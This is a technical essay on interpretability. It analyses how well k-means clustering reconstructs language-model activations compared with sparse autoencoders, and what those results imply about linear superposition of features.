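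| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Increase in loss, autoencoder | Increase in loss, with token table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

Both autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training might narrow the gap. The experiment also doesn't show how much variance a token table would explain without the autoencoder. A direct test for Pythia-70M would reconstruct each activation as the average for its token and compare the score with that of k-means. If the two scores were close, most of the clusters' success would come from the token alone.

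### Weak autoencoders

K-means may look good partly because the autoencoders in the comparison were poor. Heimersheim suspected this, since their dictionaries had only 4,096 or 16,384 entries for 512 dimensions. But he limited k-means to the same sizes, so it isn't obvious that larger dictionaries would change the result.

His top-1 code provides a stronger argument. It is an autoencoder with one active entry, and it did slightly better than k-means. Any autoencoder that uses more entries but scores below k-means is therefore worse than this single-entry one. Such a score means that training or the encoder failed, and it is little evidence of whether several features are present.

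*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a later experiment on the same model, using a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 entries trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With about 32 active entries, it explained 76% of the variance, which is within the k-means range. Some of its entries were near duplicates, and about 12% to 14% had stopped activating. The comparison is only approximate because the data and the definition of variance explained may differ.

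Training effort also differed. K-means goes over its training set many times, and someone discussing Heimersheim's result asked whether the autoencoders had made only one pass. But autoencoders usually learn from far more tokens than the 100,000 or 1 million Heimersheim gave k-means.

Autoencoders on larger models don't always score high either. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 entries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 64 active entries, it explained 85.8% of the variance. They also trained a single autoencoder to reconstruct well with any number of active entries from 1 to 128. It would be a good comparison for k-means because its training includes the case of one active entry, but they did not include a k-means baseline.

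### The random-data baseline

Heimersheim's result needs a control, because a strong clustering algorithm might explain much of the variance even in data that has no meaningful structure. He tried k-means on random data and tentatively reported that it explained 70% to 85% of the variance, close to the scores for real activations. He said he had not checked the code and that readers should not trust the figure.

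The figure can't be right for Gaussian data with equal variance in 512 dimensions. The benchmark is at most 3.7% for 16,384 centroids and 3.2% for 4,096. Testing on the training samples would inflate the score, perhaps by 15 to 30 percentage points with six samples per centroid, but that is still far too little to explain the figure.

Failing to subtract the mean when computing total variance could produce such a number. If each coordinate is uniformly random between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12 but its mean square is 1/3, so with this error a single centroid would appear to explain 75% of the variance. It is unknown whether this happened here, but Engels found the same error in the main experiment.

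Random data could also legitimately score 70% to 85% if its variance differed between directions. The best control would be Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations, like the one Abrahao used to test clusters of next tokens. If k-means scored as well on this control as on real activations, the score would reflect only the variance in each direction. A higher score on real activations would show that k-means had found additional structure, such as clusters or sparse combinations.

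Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made this kind of comparison for sparse codes in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They fitted sparse codes to the token embeddings of several small language models and estimated how many entries each vector needed. Every model's embeddings needed fewer entries than Gaussian data did. The layer activations of four small BERT models were also sparser than several kinds of control data. However, they warn that sparse sums begin to look Gaussian when there are far more features than dimensions, so a Gaussian control may be least able to detect sparse features when superposition is strong.

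### Larger models and larger codebooks

One participant in the discussion expected k-means to do worse on larger models, because small models mostly represent the current token, while in larger ones an activation belongs to many categories at once. The best later evidence is in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), where Shafran, Ronen and colleagues used k-means as a baseline for another method. They measured its error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, using codebooks of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 centroids, and compared it with the error of published autoencoders. The errors are mean squared errors per coordinate, so they are comparable only within a row.

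| Model and layer | Autoencoder | 1,000 centroids | 8,000 centroids | 32,000 centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

In three of the four layers, k-means with 32,000 centroids had 1.3 to 1.9 times the autoencoder's error. Engels's ratio for GPT-2 was 2.6, with a much smaller codebook. With 1,000 centroids, the ratios in these three layers were 1.7 to 2.6. These ratios don't support the idea that k-means falls further behind in larger models, although they also depend on how good each autoencoder is and how many entries it uses.

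Layer 8 of Llama is an exception, where even the smallest codebook had less than a third of the autoencoder's error. This contradicts the statement by Shafran and colleagues that autoencoders did better in every setting. The autoencoder's average error may be large because it fails on a few tokens with massive activations, but Shafran and colleagues did not test this explanation.

How much the error falls as the codebook grows gives a second estimate of effective dimension. This estimate doesn't require the total variance and depends less on the strongest directions.

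| Model and layer | From 1,000 to 8,000 | From 8,000 to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 29 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 28 | 24 |

The errors for layer 8 of Llama have too few digits for this calculation. The other estimates are two to three times those from the single scores on Pythia and GPT-2, but tiny compared with the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. They also fall slightly as the codebook grows, whereas they would rise in Gaussian data with smoothly declining variances, since larger codebooks start to describe weaker directions. Rounding makes the estimates for Llama uncertain.

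At these rates, doubling the codebook reduces the error by only about 5% to 7%. If the last measured rate continued, k-means would need about a million centroids to match the autoencoder at layer 18 of Gemma, 18 million at layer 6, and 26 million at layer 22 of Llama. The Gemma autoencoders have about 65,000 entries. The centroid counts are extrapolated well beyond the largest codebook tested, so only their rough size is meaningful.

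Token identity doesn't seem to explain all of these results. Shafran and colleagues fitted a more flexible clustering model, initialised with k-means, and used a language model to label some of the clusters. Many clusters in Gemma were specific to a token or a narrow pattern of words, especially when the clustering model had more clusters. Most clusters in Llama covered broad topics, even when there were 32,000. Yet the error of k-means relative to the autoencoder was similar at layer 22 of Llama and layer 6 of Gemma.

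All of these k-means comparisons measure squared error in the activations. No published experiment appears to have replaced a language model's activations with their nearest centroids and reported the effect on the model's loss. Heimersheim considered that loss more important than reconstruction, and k-means might do much worse on it, because a direction with little variance can still affect the next token even though representing it barely reduces squared error. His script already gives k-means the same interface as the autoencoders in *SAEBench*, which includes a test of the model's loss, so the experiment would need little new code.

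## What is gained by allowing several choices or a local correction

A k-means code uses a single vector, gives it a fixed strength, and returns the same output for every input in a region. Relaxing these restrictions one at a time shows which causes most of the error.

### Free intensity or several choices

In the earlier example, five of 1,000 perpendicular features were active, all with strength 1. Suppose instead that each active feature has a strength drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2. Every code in this table stores 1,000 vectors, one per feature.

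| Code | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One choice, fixed intensity (k-means) | 42% |
| One choice, free intensity (top-1) | 43% |
| All five active features, fixed intensity | 75% |
| All five active features, free intensity | 100% |

Adding a free intensity to a single choice gains only one percentage point, because k-means already groups activations by their strongest feature and the largest of five strengths doesn't vary much. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the other four features. Heimersheim's top-1 code for Pythia-70M showed a similarly small gain, although it reused the k-means centroids.

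Even when a code can make several choices, fixing their intensity makes reconstruction less accurate, as the third row shows. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this in small language models by forcing every active autoencoder entry to have a coefficient of exactly 1. Reconstruction error increased, and the models predicted the next token less well when the binary coders' output replaced the original activations. Some entries also came to fire on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no entry fired on more than 10% when intensities were free. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these entries encode information that the intensities would otherwise have held.

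### Sums of several codebooks

A code can make several choices without free intensities by using M codebooks with K vectors each. It picks one vector from each codebook and adds them:

x̂ = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M

Adding one vector from each of M codebooks, each with K vectors, can produce up to K^M different sums from M × K stored vectors. With M = 4 and K = 256, 1,024 stored vectors can produce up to 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, sums. If each vector has 512 two-byte numbers, the four codebooks take up 1 megabyte, while a single codebook with 4.3 billion centroids would take up 4.4 terabytes.

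Thorpe's coloured shapes are the ideal case. A codebook of four colours and another of four shapes reproduce all sixteen objects from eight vectors. Each codebook is a one-hot code for one property, which is enough because an object has only one colour and one shape.

Features that don't exclude each other fit less well. Suppose we divide the 1,000 features at random into M groups, and give each group a codebook with one vector per feature plus a zero vector for "none". If two active features fall into the same group, the code can represent only one of them. With five features active at strength 1, the results for about 1,000 stored vectors are:

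| Codebooks M | Vectors in each K | Possible sums | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20% |
| 2 | 512 | 262,144 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.3 billion | 61% |
| 16 | 64 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 88% |

A single codebook needed 166 million centroids to explain 60%. Every row of this table uses the same number of stored vectors, so most of the error comes from allowing only one choice when activations are sums of features.

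Quirke and colleagues include a version of this code among their binary coders. It divides the entries into k groups, keeps the largest entry in each, and sets its coefficient to 1 if the entry is positive and 0 otherwise. They trained it with 32 groups to predict the output of a network block, with an added linear path from input to output. In a test that used the active entries to detect labelled concepts, it scored between 67.6 and 76.8 at four layers, against 60.3 to 74.7 for a version with free intensities. The code therefore retains useful information with only one vector per group, although the binary coders reconstructed less accurately.

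### Product and residual quantization

Engineers have two standard ways to learn several codebooks. *Product quantization* cuts each vector into pieces:

1. Subtract the mean and, optionally, rotate the coordinates.
2. Split the coordinates into M segments.
3. Run k-means separately on each segment.
4. Describe a vector by its nearest centroid in every segment, and reconstruct it by joining those centroids together.

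Joining is a form of addition in which each stored vector is zero outside its own segment. Liberty and colleagues prove that for Gaussian data, the best rotation uses the principal components. They also show that a random rotation is close to the worst choice.

Product quantization can explain more variance than a single codebook while storing far fewer numbers. For example, 512 equally strong Gaussian directions can be split into 32 segments of 16, each with its own codebook of 256 centroids. Each centroid has only 16 coordinates, so the 32 codebooks together take up as much space as 256 full-length vectors. In the measurements reported earlier, 256 centroids explained 42% of the variance of 16 equal directions, so the product code also explains 42% overall. A single codebook of 16,384 full-length centroids explains at most 4%. The product code needs a longer message, 256 bits instead of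 14. These Gaussian data contain no sparse features, so a good score for product quantization isn't evidence that features exist.

Product quantization also splits features across segments. In a layer with superposition, a feature's direction usually has nonzero coordinates in every segment, so each segment contains a part of each of the five active features. Running k-means within a segment therefore has the same problem with combinations as before, but in fewer dimensions. An autoencoder entry spans all the coordinates, so it can represent a whole feature.

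*Residual quantization* keeps the vectors at full length and chooses them in sequence. It runs k-means on the activations, subtracts the nearest centroid from each, then runs k-means on the residuals, and continues this way for M stages. For the two fair yes/no features used earlier, the first stage places two centroids at (0, ½) and (1, ½). The residuals are (0, ½) and (0, −½), so a second stage with two vectors removes the remaining error. Twenty such features need 20 stages of two vectors, or 40 vectors in total, whereas k-means alone would need 1,048,576 centroids.

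Residual quantization is wasteful when features are sparse. If five of 1,000 features are active at a time, five stages could rebuild any activation exactly by each storing all 1,000 feature directions. But any stage might pick any feature, so each codebook needs its own copy of all of them, for a total of 5,000 vectors. An autoencoder needs only 1,000 because it can choose any set of entries from a single dictionary. It also chooses them in one step and gives each its own intensity.

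### Codebooks inside a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) modified working transformers by replacing the activation at chosen points with the sum of the k stored vectors closest to it in angle, each with coefficient 1. They then continued to train the whole network so that it could adapt to this restriction.

The first test used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, where each state is written as two digits and allows ten successors. The measure was how often the network produced a permitted transition.

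| Vectors chosen, k | Codebook size | Permitted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| no codebook | – | 96.8% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 63.7% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 76.3% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 91.5% |
| 128 | 20,000 | 95.8% |

The network did better with four choices from 2,000 vectors than with one choice from 10,000. With one choice, it also learned entries for combinations, as expected from the counting argument. Some entries responded only to a particular digit after a particular state, such as a 9 after state 48. There are 686 such combinations, and in later layers the network often merged those that led to similar next digits. However, one choice was nearly enough when Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks only on the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, and that version reached 96.4%.

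They also tried a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Without codebooks, it predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time. Accuracy was 46.7% with eight choices per attention head and 48.4% with 64. Codebooks on the feedforward blocks did worse, at 42.5% with 100 choices. Splitting those activations into 16 segments with separate codebooks, as in product quantization, raised this to 48.5%. Most of that gain may be due to a change in training, since a higher learning rate for the codebooks added four to five points by itself.

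These scores depend on the network adapting to the code. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell from about 46% to 31%, or to 28% if the codebooks learned only to reconstruct activations. So eight fixed vectors per attention head lose much of what an unmodified model uses. This test is close to the missing experiment that would measure model loss with k-means, but their code chose vectors by angle and used several at once.

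### The best correction within a region

A code can instead keep its single choice of region and describe where in the region the activation lies. Budd and colleagues work out the best way to do this with a *piecewise affine* autoencoder, which applies a separate linear map and offset in each region. In region i, the best reconstruction is

G(x) = mᵢ + Σⱼ (vⱼ · (x − mᵢ)) vⱼ

where mᵢ is the mean of the region's activations and the vⱼ are its leading principal components. The result is clustering plus local PCA. If the training objective charges a price λ for each coefficient, the optimal code keeps exactly those components whose variance within the region exceeds λ. Regions with more internal variation therefore get more coefficients.

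The local correction works well when a region has few degrees of freedom. In the earlier example of 50 contexts that each left three of 20 features free, k-means needed 400 centroids. Fifty means, each with three local directions, reproduce all the same points with 200 vectors and can also represent varying feature strengths.

A local correction hardly helps when features combine freely. With one region for each of 1,000 features, the other four active features can be any of the remaining 999, so adding ten local directions per region raises the variance explained only from 19.9% to 20.7% and requires storing 11,000 vectors in total.

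A drawback of local PCA, as Budd and colleagues point out, is that the j-th coefficient in one region is unrelated to the j-th coefficient in another. It might indicate the plural in one region and formality in the next. A feature that varies in 8,000 regions also needs 8,000 copies, each learned from only that region's activations. A sparse autoencoder uses the same vector for the feature everywhere, but fits each region less exactly. In a small test with three clusters of points in a plane, the autoencoder had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one local component.

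### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues applied a probabilistic version of this idea to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A *mixture of factor analyzers* models an activation from region i as

x = μᵢ + Wᵢz + ε

Here μᵢ is the region's centroid, Wᵢ contains ten local directions, z contains ten Gaussian coordinates, and ε is noise. The mixture model assigns each activation to the region under which it is most probable, so the assignment depends on a region's shape and size as well as the distance to its centroid. They fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations at two layers of each model.

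The table compares the mixtures' mean squared errors per coordinate with the k-means and autoencoder errors given earlier. The mixtures store 11 vectors per region.

| Model and layer | k-means, 32,000 centroids | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 8,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
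| Llama, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

A mixture of 1,000 regions did at least as well as 32,000 centroids in every layer, with about a third as many stored vectors. At equal numbers of regions, the local directions removed 25% to 32% of the k-means error in the three layers where the rounded figures are precise enough to calculate it. In the example of freely combining features, ten directions removed only 1%, so variation within real regions is much more concentrated in a few directions. A few strong directions shared by all regions could also produce this result. Adding the same ten directions to every centroid would be a useful control for this.

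The largest mixture beat the autoencoder at layer 18 of Gemma and layer 8 of Llama, but it stores 352,000 vectors, compared with about 65,000 in the Gemma autoencoder and 131,000 in the Llama one. The 8,000-region mixture is closer in size, with 88,000 vectors, and its error was higher than the autoencoder's everywhere except at layer 8 of Llama.

Some regions were narrow. One in Llama contained the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Others were broad, such as a region for film and television genres with local directions for fantasy, sitcoms and spy thrillers. Variation was more often grammatical within narrow regions and more often about meaning within broad ones. Larger concepts extended over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three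 nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three.

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each reconstruction people could interpret. They divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts, using 50 activations for each method. The mixtures scored 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29, but the two methods faced different tests:

- A mixture's reconstruction has only two parts, the centroid and the combined local correction. The correction passed if the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours in the region that the most distant points lacked.
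- An autoencoder's reconstruction has a part for every active entry. An entry passed only if an existing written description of it fitted the current text, as judged by a language model.

Weighting by length may also favour the mixture. If all activations share a large mean, every centroid includes it. With a centroid of length 10 and a correction of length 3, an interpretable centroid gives a score of 0.77 even if the correction isn't interpretable. The autoencoder's offset also contains such a mean, but the score doesn't count the offset as a part. The gap between 0.96 and 0.29 therefore doesn't reliably show which method is easier to interpret.

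### What the centroids leave out

An ablation by Shafran and colleagues shows more directly what a single choice can't represent. They used benchmark tasks in which a method must find the part of an activation that determines a specific fact, such as a city's country or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The method selects some components of its code, and the benchmark tests whether changing them changes the model's answer as expected. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma in per cent.

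| Fact | Full mixture | Centroids only | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86 | 86 | 72 |
| Language | 64 | 64 | 59 |
| Country | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Position of the correct answer | 80 | 39 | 65 |

Centroids alone were enough for the facts about cities, but accuracy on the answer's position fell by half, probably because the position can vary independently of the question. Centroids that group activations by the question's content can't indicate the position unless there is a separate centroid for each combination of content and position.

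The code needed both a choice of region and a correction within it. A single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions, matched the mixture on the facts about cities but reached only 35% on the position. The mixtures were small, with 25 to 50 regions for the city tasks and 100 to 250 for multiple choice, and Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's own prompts. A larger codebook might have had room for combinations of question and position.

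Another option is to allow several corrections at once. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe an autoencoder whose entries are small subspaces, called blocks, instead of single directions. It keeps the few blocks with the largest coefficients and adds their contributions. It recovered curved shapes from artificial sums much better than a standard autoencoder did, and using blocks also improved the mixture of factor analyzers. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks with 16 available dimensions rarely used more than about four. The only real networks they tested were vision models, so it is unclear whether language models would give similar results.

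### Steering by centroid and by direction

Researchers steer a model by changing an activation and observing how the output changes. With a centroid μ, Shafran and colleagues move the activation x part of the way towards it:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

With an autoencoder entry w, the usual method adds the entry's direction, x′ = x + αw.

If activations are sums of features, adding a feature's direction has a different effect from moving towards a centroid. Suppose an activation contains "French", "legal" and "formal", each at strength 1, and we want to add "sport". Adding 0.4 of the sport direction leaves the other three unchanged. Moving 40% of the way towards a centroid that contains only "sport" also gives sport a strength of 0.4, but reduces the other three to 0.6. They shrink because a centroid specifies a value for every feature, including zero for those it doesn't contain.

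In the experiments, centroids nevertheless often steered better than autoencoder entries. The score combined the generated text's fluency with how well it matched a target concept. The median score for centroids was roughly double the autoencoder's in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though centroids did worse at Llama's layer 8. In a test at one layer of Gemma, adding centroids instead of moving towards them halved their mean score, from 0.24 to 0.12. Text steered by centroids was somewhat less fluent, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 in Gemma against 0.97 to 1.00 for autoencoder entries. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

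All the generated texts continued the words "I think that", which contain almost nothing to preserve. The test therefore favours a strong push towards the concept and barely penalises the loss of other features. A fairer comparison would use prompts with a definite language, topic and style, and check whether the continuations keep them.

Tamkin and colleagues found a similar advantage for replacing the whole code. Without steering, football appeared in 7.5% of the texts their language model generated. Replacing one of the eight chosen vectors in the relevant attention heads with a football vector raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%.

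### Sparse codes and new combinations

Unlike a k-means codebook, a sparse dictionary can in principle represent unseen combinations of features, but an autoencoder must first learn the right dictionary and then choose the right entries. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether autoencoders do both, using artificial activations with known features and more features than dimensions, and withholding some combinations from training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3.

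They compared autoencoders with *per-sample sparse coding*, which solves a new optimisation problem for each activation y. Given a dictionary W, it looks for the coefficients h that minimise

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

An autoencoder's encoder instead estimates the coefficients in a single step, using weights that it learned from the training combinations.

With the true dictionary, per-sample coding handled the new combinations. A classifier using the resulting coefficients was about 97% accurate at telling whether one feature was above half strength, for every number of features from 50 to 10,000. The autoencoders failed to recover the features in new combinations, and more training data did not close the gap.

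Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with per-sample coding but kept its dictionary. This barely helped, because many of the dictionary's vectors pointed in the wrong directions. Merging features, as described earlier, could cause this, since an entry for the sum of features 1 and 2 fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3.

Alternating between coding each sample and updating the dictionary worked better on small problems. With 100 features, ten active at once and 47 dimensions, the average correlation between recovered and true intensities rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 samples. With 10,000 features, the correlation was about 0.3, so this method doesn't yet work at the scale language models probably require.

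On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the alternating method gave slightly more useful codes than a TopK autoencoder. Classifiers using its codes averaged 95.8% on eight text-classification tasks, against 94.6% for the autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. But the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so nobody has measured how often autoencoders for language models fail on new combinations.

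## What the k-means results imply about linear superposition

K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations with at most 16,384 centroids. To interpret those scores, we need to know what k-means would score on sums of features and on clusters.

### Predictions of the two extremes

Suppose that 1,000 equally strong yes/no features switch on independently. The entropy cap derived earlier then limits how much variance 16,384 centroids can explain:

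| Average number of features active | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 21% |

A score of 72% is possible only if about two features are active at a time. With 100,000 features, even two active features would limit the score to 45%. A sparse code with the right dictionary would do much better. If s features were active, each additional entry in the code would explain about 1/s of the variance until every active feature had an entry.

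At the opposite extreme, activations form 10,000 equally common clusters with no variation inside them. If all the cluster centres are equally far apart, K centroids explain about K/10,000 of the variance, whichever clusters k-means merges. So 2,500 centroids explain about 25%, 5,000 explain about 50%, and 10,000 explain all of it. With 10,000 or more centroids, raising L0 above 1 brings no benefit.

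| | Equal features that combine freely | Pure clusters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 16,384 centroids | 36% or less with five active | 100% if there are no more clusters than centroids | 72–87% in Pythia-70M |
| Effect of doubling the codebook | small | sudden fall in error at the true number of clusters | error falls by 5–7% in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Effect of raising L0 | steady gain | none | from 87% to 95% in GPT-2 |

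The k-means scores are too high for data made of many equal features that combine freely, and the gain from extra active entries rules out pure clusters. The gradual fall in error is weaker evidence against clusters, because there could be more clusters than the largest number of centroids tested (32,000), and because clusters that form larger groups would also produce a gradual fall.

### Intermediate versions that fit

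Features of unequal strength can produce the measured pattern. In the earlier example with one dominant feature, 10,000 centroids, one per token, explained 80% of the variance, and a sparse code could explain the remaining 20% with five more active entries. Features that mostly occur in fixed groups can also produce the pattern, as in the example of 50 contexts.

Clusters with internal variation also fit the k-means results, and they can describe the same data as a sum of features. In the token example, one feature dominates the sum, so the activations also form 10,000 clusters, each with some variation around its centre. The important question is whether the same directions recur in different clusters. If "formal" shifts an activation in the same direction whatever the token, a dictionary can store that direction once. If every cluster has its own directions, features add within a cluster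 but have no common meaning across clusters.

K-means scores 80% in either case. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by subtracting the centroids, fitting a sparse dictionary to the residuals from half of the clusters, and measuring how well it reconstructs the residuals from the other half.

Heimersheim concluded that his corrected result was not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders. He had thought their reconstruction scores were solid evidence for superposition, because describing 512 dimensions with about 100 active entries seemed to require the right structure. He then tried k-means to see whether a method that assumes clusters could do as well.

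His conclusion holds for the intermediate versions of the hypothesis, which predict similar scores. It is too cautious for the simplest version, in which many equally strong features combine freely, because k-means could not score 72% on such data.

### Does a better autoencoder score support superposition?

Autoencoders often explain more variance than k-means, but this doesn't show that they have found the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types they tested explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, had entries closely aligned with only three of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered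 99.9% of the features.

When some features were much more common than others, each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones.

K-means would do far worse on such data. For 3,200 centroids and 100 roughly equal directions, the Gaussian benchmark is 15%, so the autoencoders should lead by about 50 percentage points. In GPT-2 they led by eight, so real activations are evidently much easier for a one-hot code to represent than these artificial sums.

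Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 between each dictionary vector and its random starting direction. These autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted training. The restriction was fairly loose, since a vector that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Even so, a gain from raising L0 is weak evidence for a particular set of features.

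### Variance the model doesn't use

A model may ignore much of the variance in its activations and depend on directions that contain very little of it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns in the data, from "features of the model", which are the variables that the model's computations use.

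The post gives the example of ten neurons that approximate x². The next layer reads only one weighted sum of these neurons, so the nine perpendicular directions don't affect it. K-means could reconstruct the ten activations well, because they lie on a curve determined by x, but the centroids would not show which direction the next layer reads. An autoencoder trained on the same activations would have the same problem.

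This objection weakens the k-means evidence against superposition. A codebook might explain 87% of the variance and still omit many features that affect the output. Measuring the model's loss after replacing activations with centroids would show how much the omission matters but would not identify the features, so the post recommends using information from other layers or from the weights.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

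Readable autoencoder entries don't settle the question either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

A language model described each sampled entry, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the entry. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores on this test and similar reconstruction scores. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, which Heimersheim used, than for the largest.

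Random transformers still receive structured input, because each token has the same embedding vector every time it occurs. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence a new random vector, the descriptions scored near chance. Entries in the random models also tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas those in the trained models became less specific to single tokens in later layers.

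They suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve or amplify. An autoencoder trained on a random transformer could then be finding real structure in the text, even though the network has learned nothing. K-means needs the same control, a run on a randomly weighted Pythia-70M. If it scored about as well there as on the trained model, much of its success would come from the token embeddings and the architecture.

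### Regions instead of directions

Some researchers think that regions of activation space, rather than directions, are the units of meaning. One reason is that networks with piecewise linear neurons divide the space into *polytopes*, flat-sided regions within which the later layers compute a single linear function. In the discussion of Heimersheim's experiment, one participant argued that k-means is a natural way to find meaningful regions, so its success should not be surprising. Heimersheim replied that this view would be a major departure from the mainstream one in interpretability.

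*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) gives some support to the idea. It describes regions of a transformer's activation space where the model produces very similar outputs. These regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. Shafran and colleagues also model activations as regions, with a few directions of variation inside each.

But activations can fall into separate regions and still be sums of features. The sixteen coloured shapes occupy sixteen separate regions, and the network could process every point in a region the same way, even though each activation is the sum of a colour and a shape. A proponent of the polytope view similarly noted that a region can have one meaning and still contain a combination of features that clustering won't separate.

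New combinations are also hard to explain on a pure region view. Another participant in that discussion asked how a network would extract what photos of sunny days have in common and apply it to a photo of a duck. If features add, the network can add the "sunny" direction, but if only regions have meaning, it needs some other rule for getting from "duck" to "duck on a sunny day".

### Composed and factored features

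Even if activations are sums of features, a single layer may not show which features the model uses. Suppose the model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. A dictionary can have one entry for each of the four objects, with one active at a time, or one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. Training an autoencoder for sparsity favours the four object entries. The Apollo post calls these entries composed features, and it calls the separate colours and shapes a product representation, also known as factored features. If later layers use colour and shape separately, the autoencoder has learned the wrong features.

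Sparsity doesn't always favour the composed features. The discussion of the post includes a counterexample with two groups of nine features, where an average of three are active in each group. If exactly three are active in each, with strength 1, three different codes can reconstruct the activations perfectly:

| Code | Stored vectors | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| One centroid per combination | 7,056 | 1 |
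| Composed features, one per pair | 81 | 9 |
| Factored features | 18 | 6 |

There are 84 ways to choose three features from nine in each of the two groups, so k-means needs 84² = 7,056 centroids. The composed dictionary has an entry for every pair of features, one from each group. Nine pairs are active at once, and each has strength ⅓ because every active feature appears in three of them. The factored dictionary adds the six active features.

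In general, if *a* features are active in one group and *b* in the other, the composed code uses *a* × *b* entries and the factored code uses *a* + *b*. The composed code is sparser only when one of the groups has a single active feature. An autoencoder should therefore learn the 18 factored features in the counterexample.

But the model may not use the sparsest features. Its later layers might read the 81 pairs because some computation depends on which features occur together. The activations would be the same either way, so neither k-means nor an autoencoder can show which features the model uses. A codebook of 16,384 centroids could also reconstruct this example perfectly, although the activations are sums of six features.

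### Addition, dimension and number

Researchers usually state the linear superposition hypothesis as three claims: features add, each feature has one dimension, and a layer has more features than dimensions. K-means results are relevant mainly to the first claim, and only insofar as they reflect how many combinations of features occur.

A perfect k-means score doesn't rule out addition, as the example of 50 contexts showed, and a poor score can come from other kinds of structure, such as a large Gaussian cloud. Whether an activation is a sum of features can also depend on how we describe it. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. One computation might read "elephant" from the activation while another reads "size", but the activation isn't the sum of the animal and all its attributes, because that would count the elephant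 twice. If only one animal is present at a time, 1,000 centroids reconstruct the activations exactly but don't show which description the model uses.

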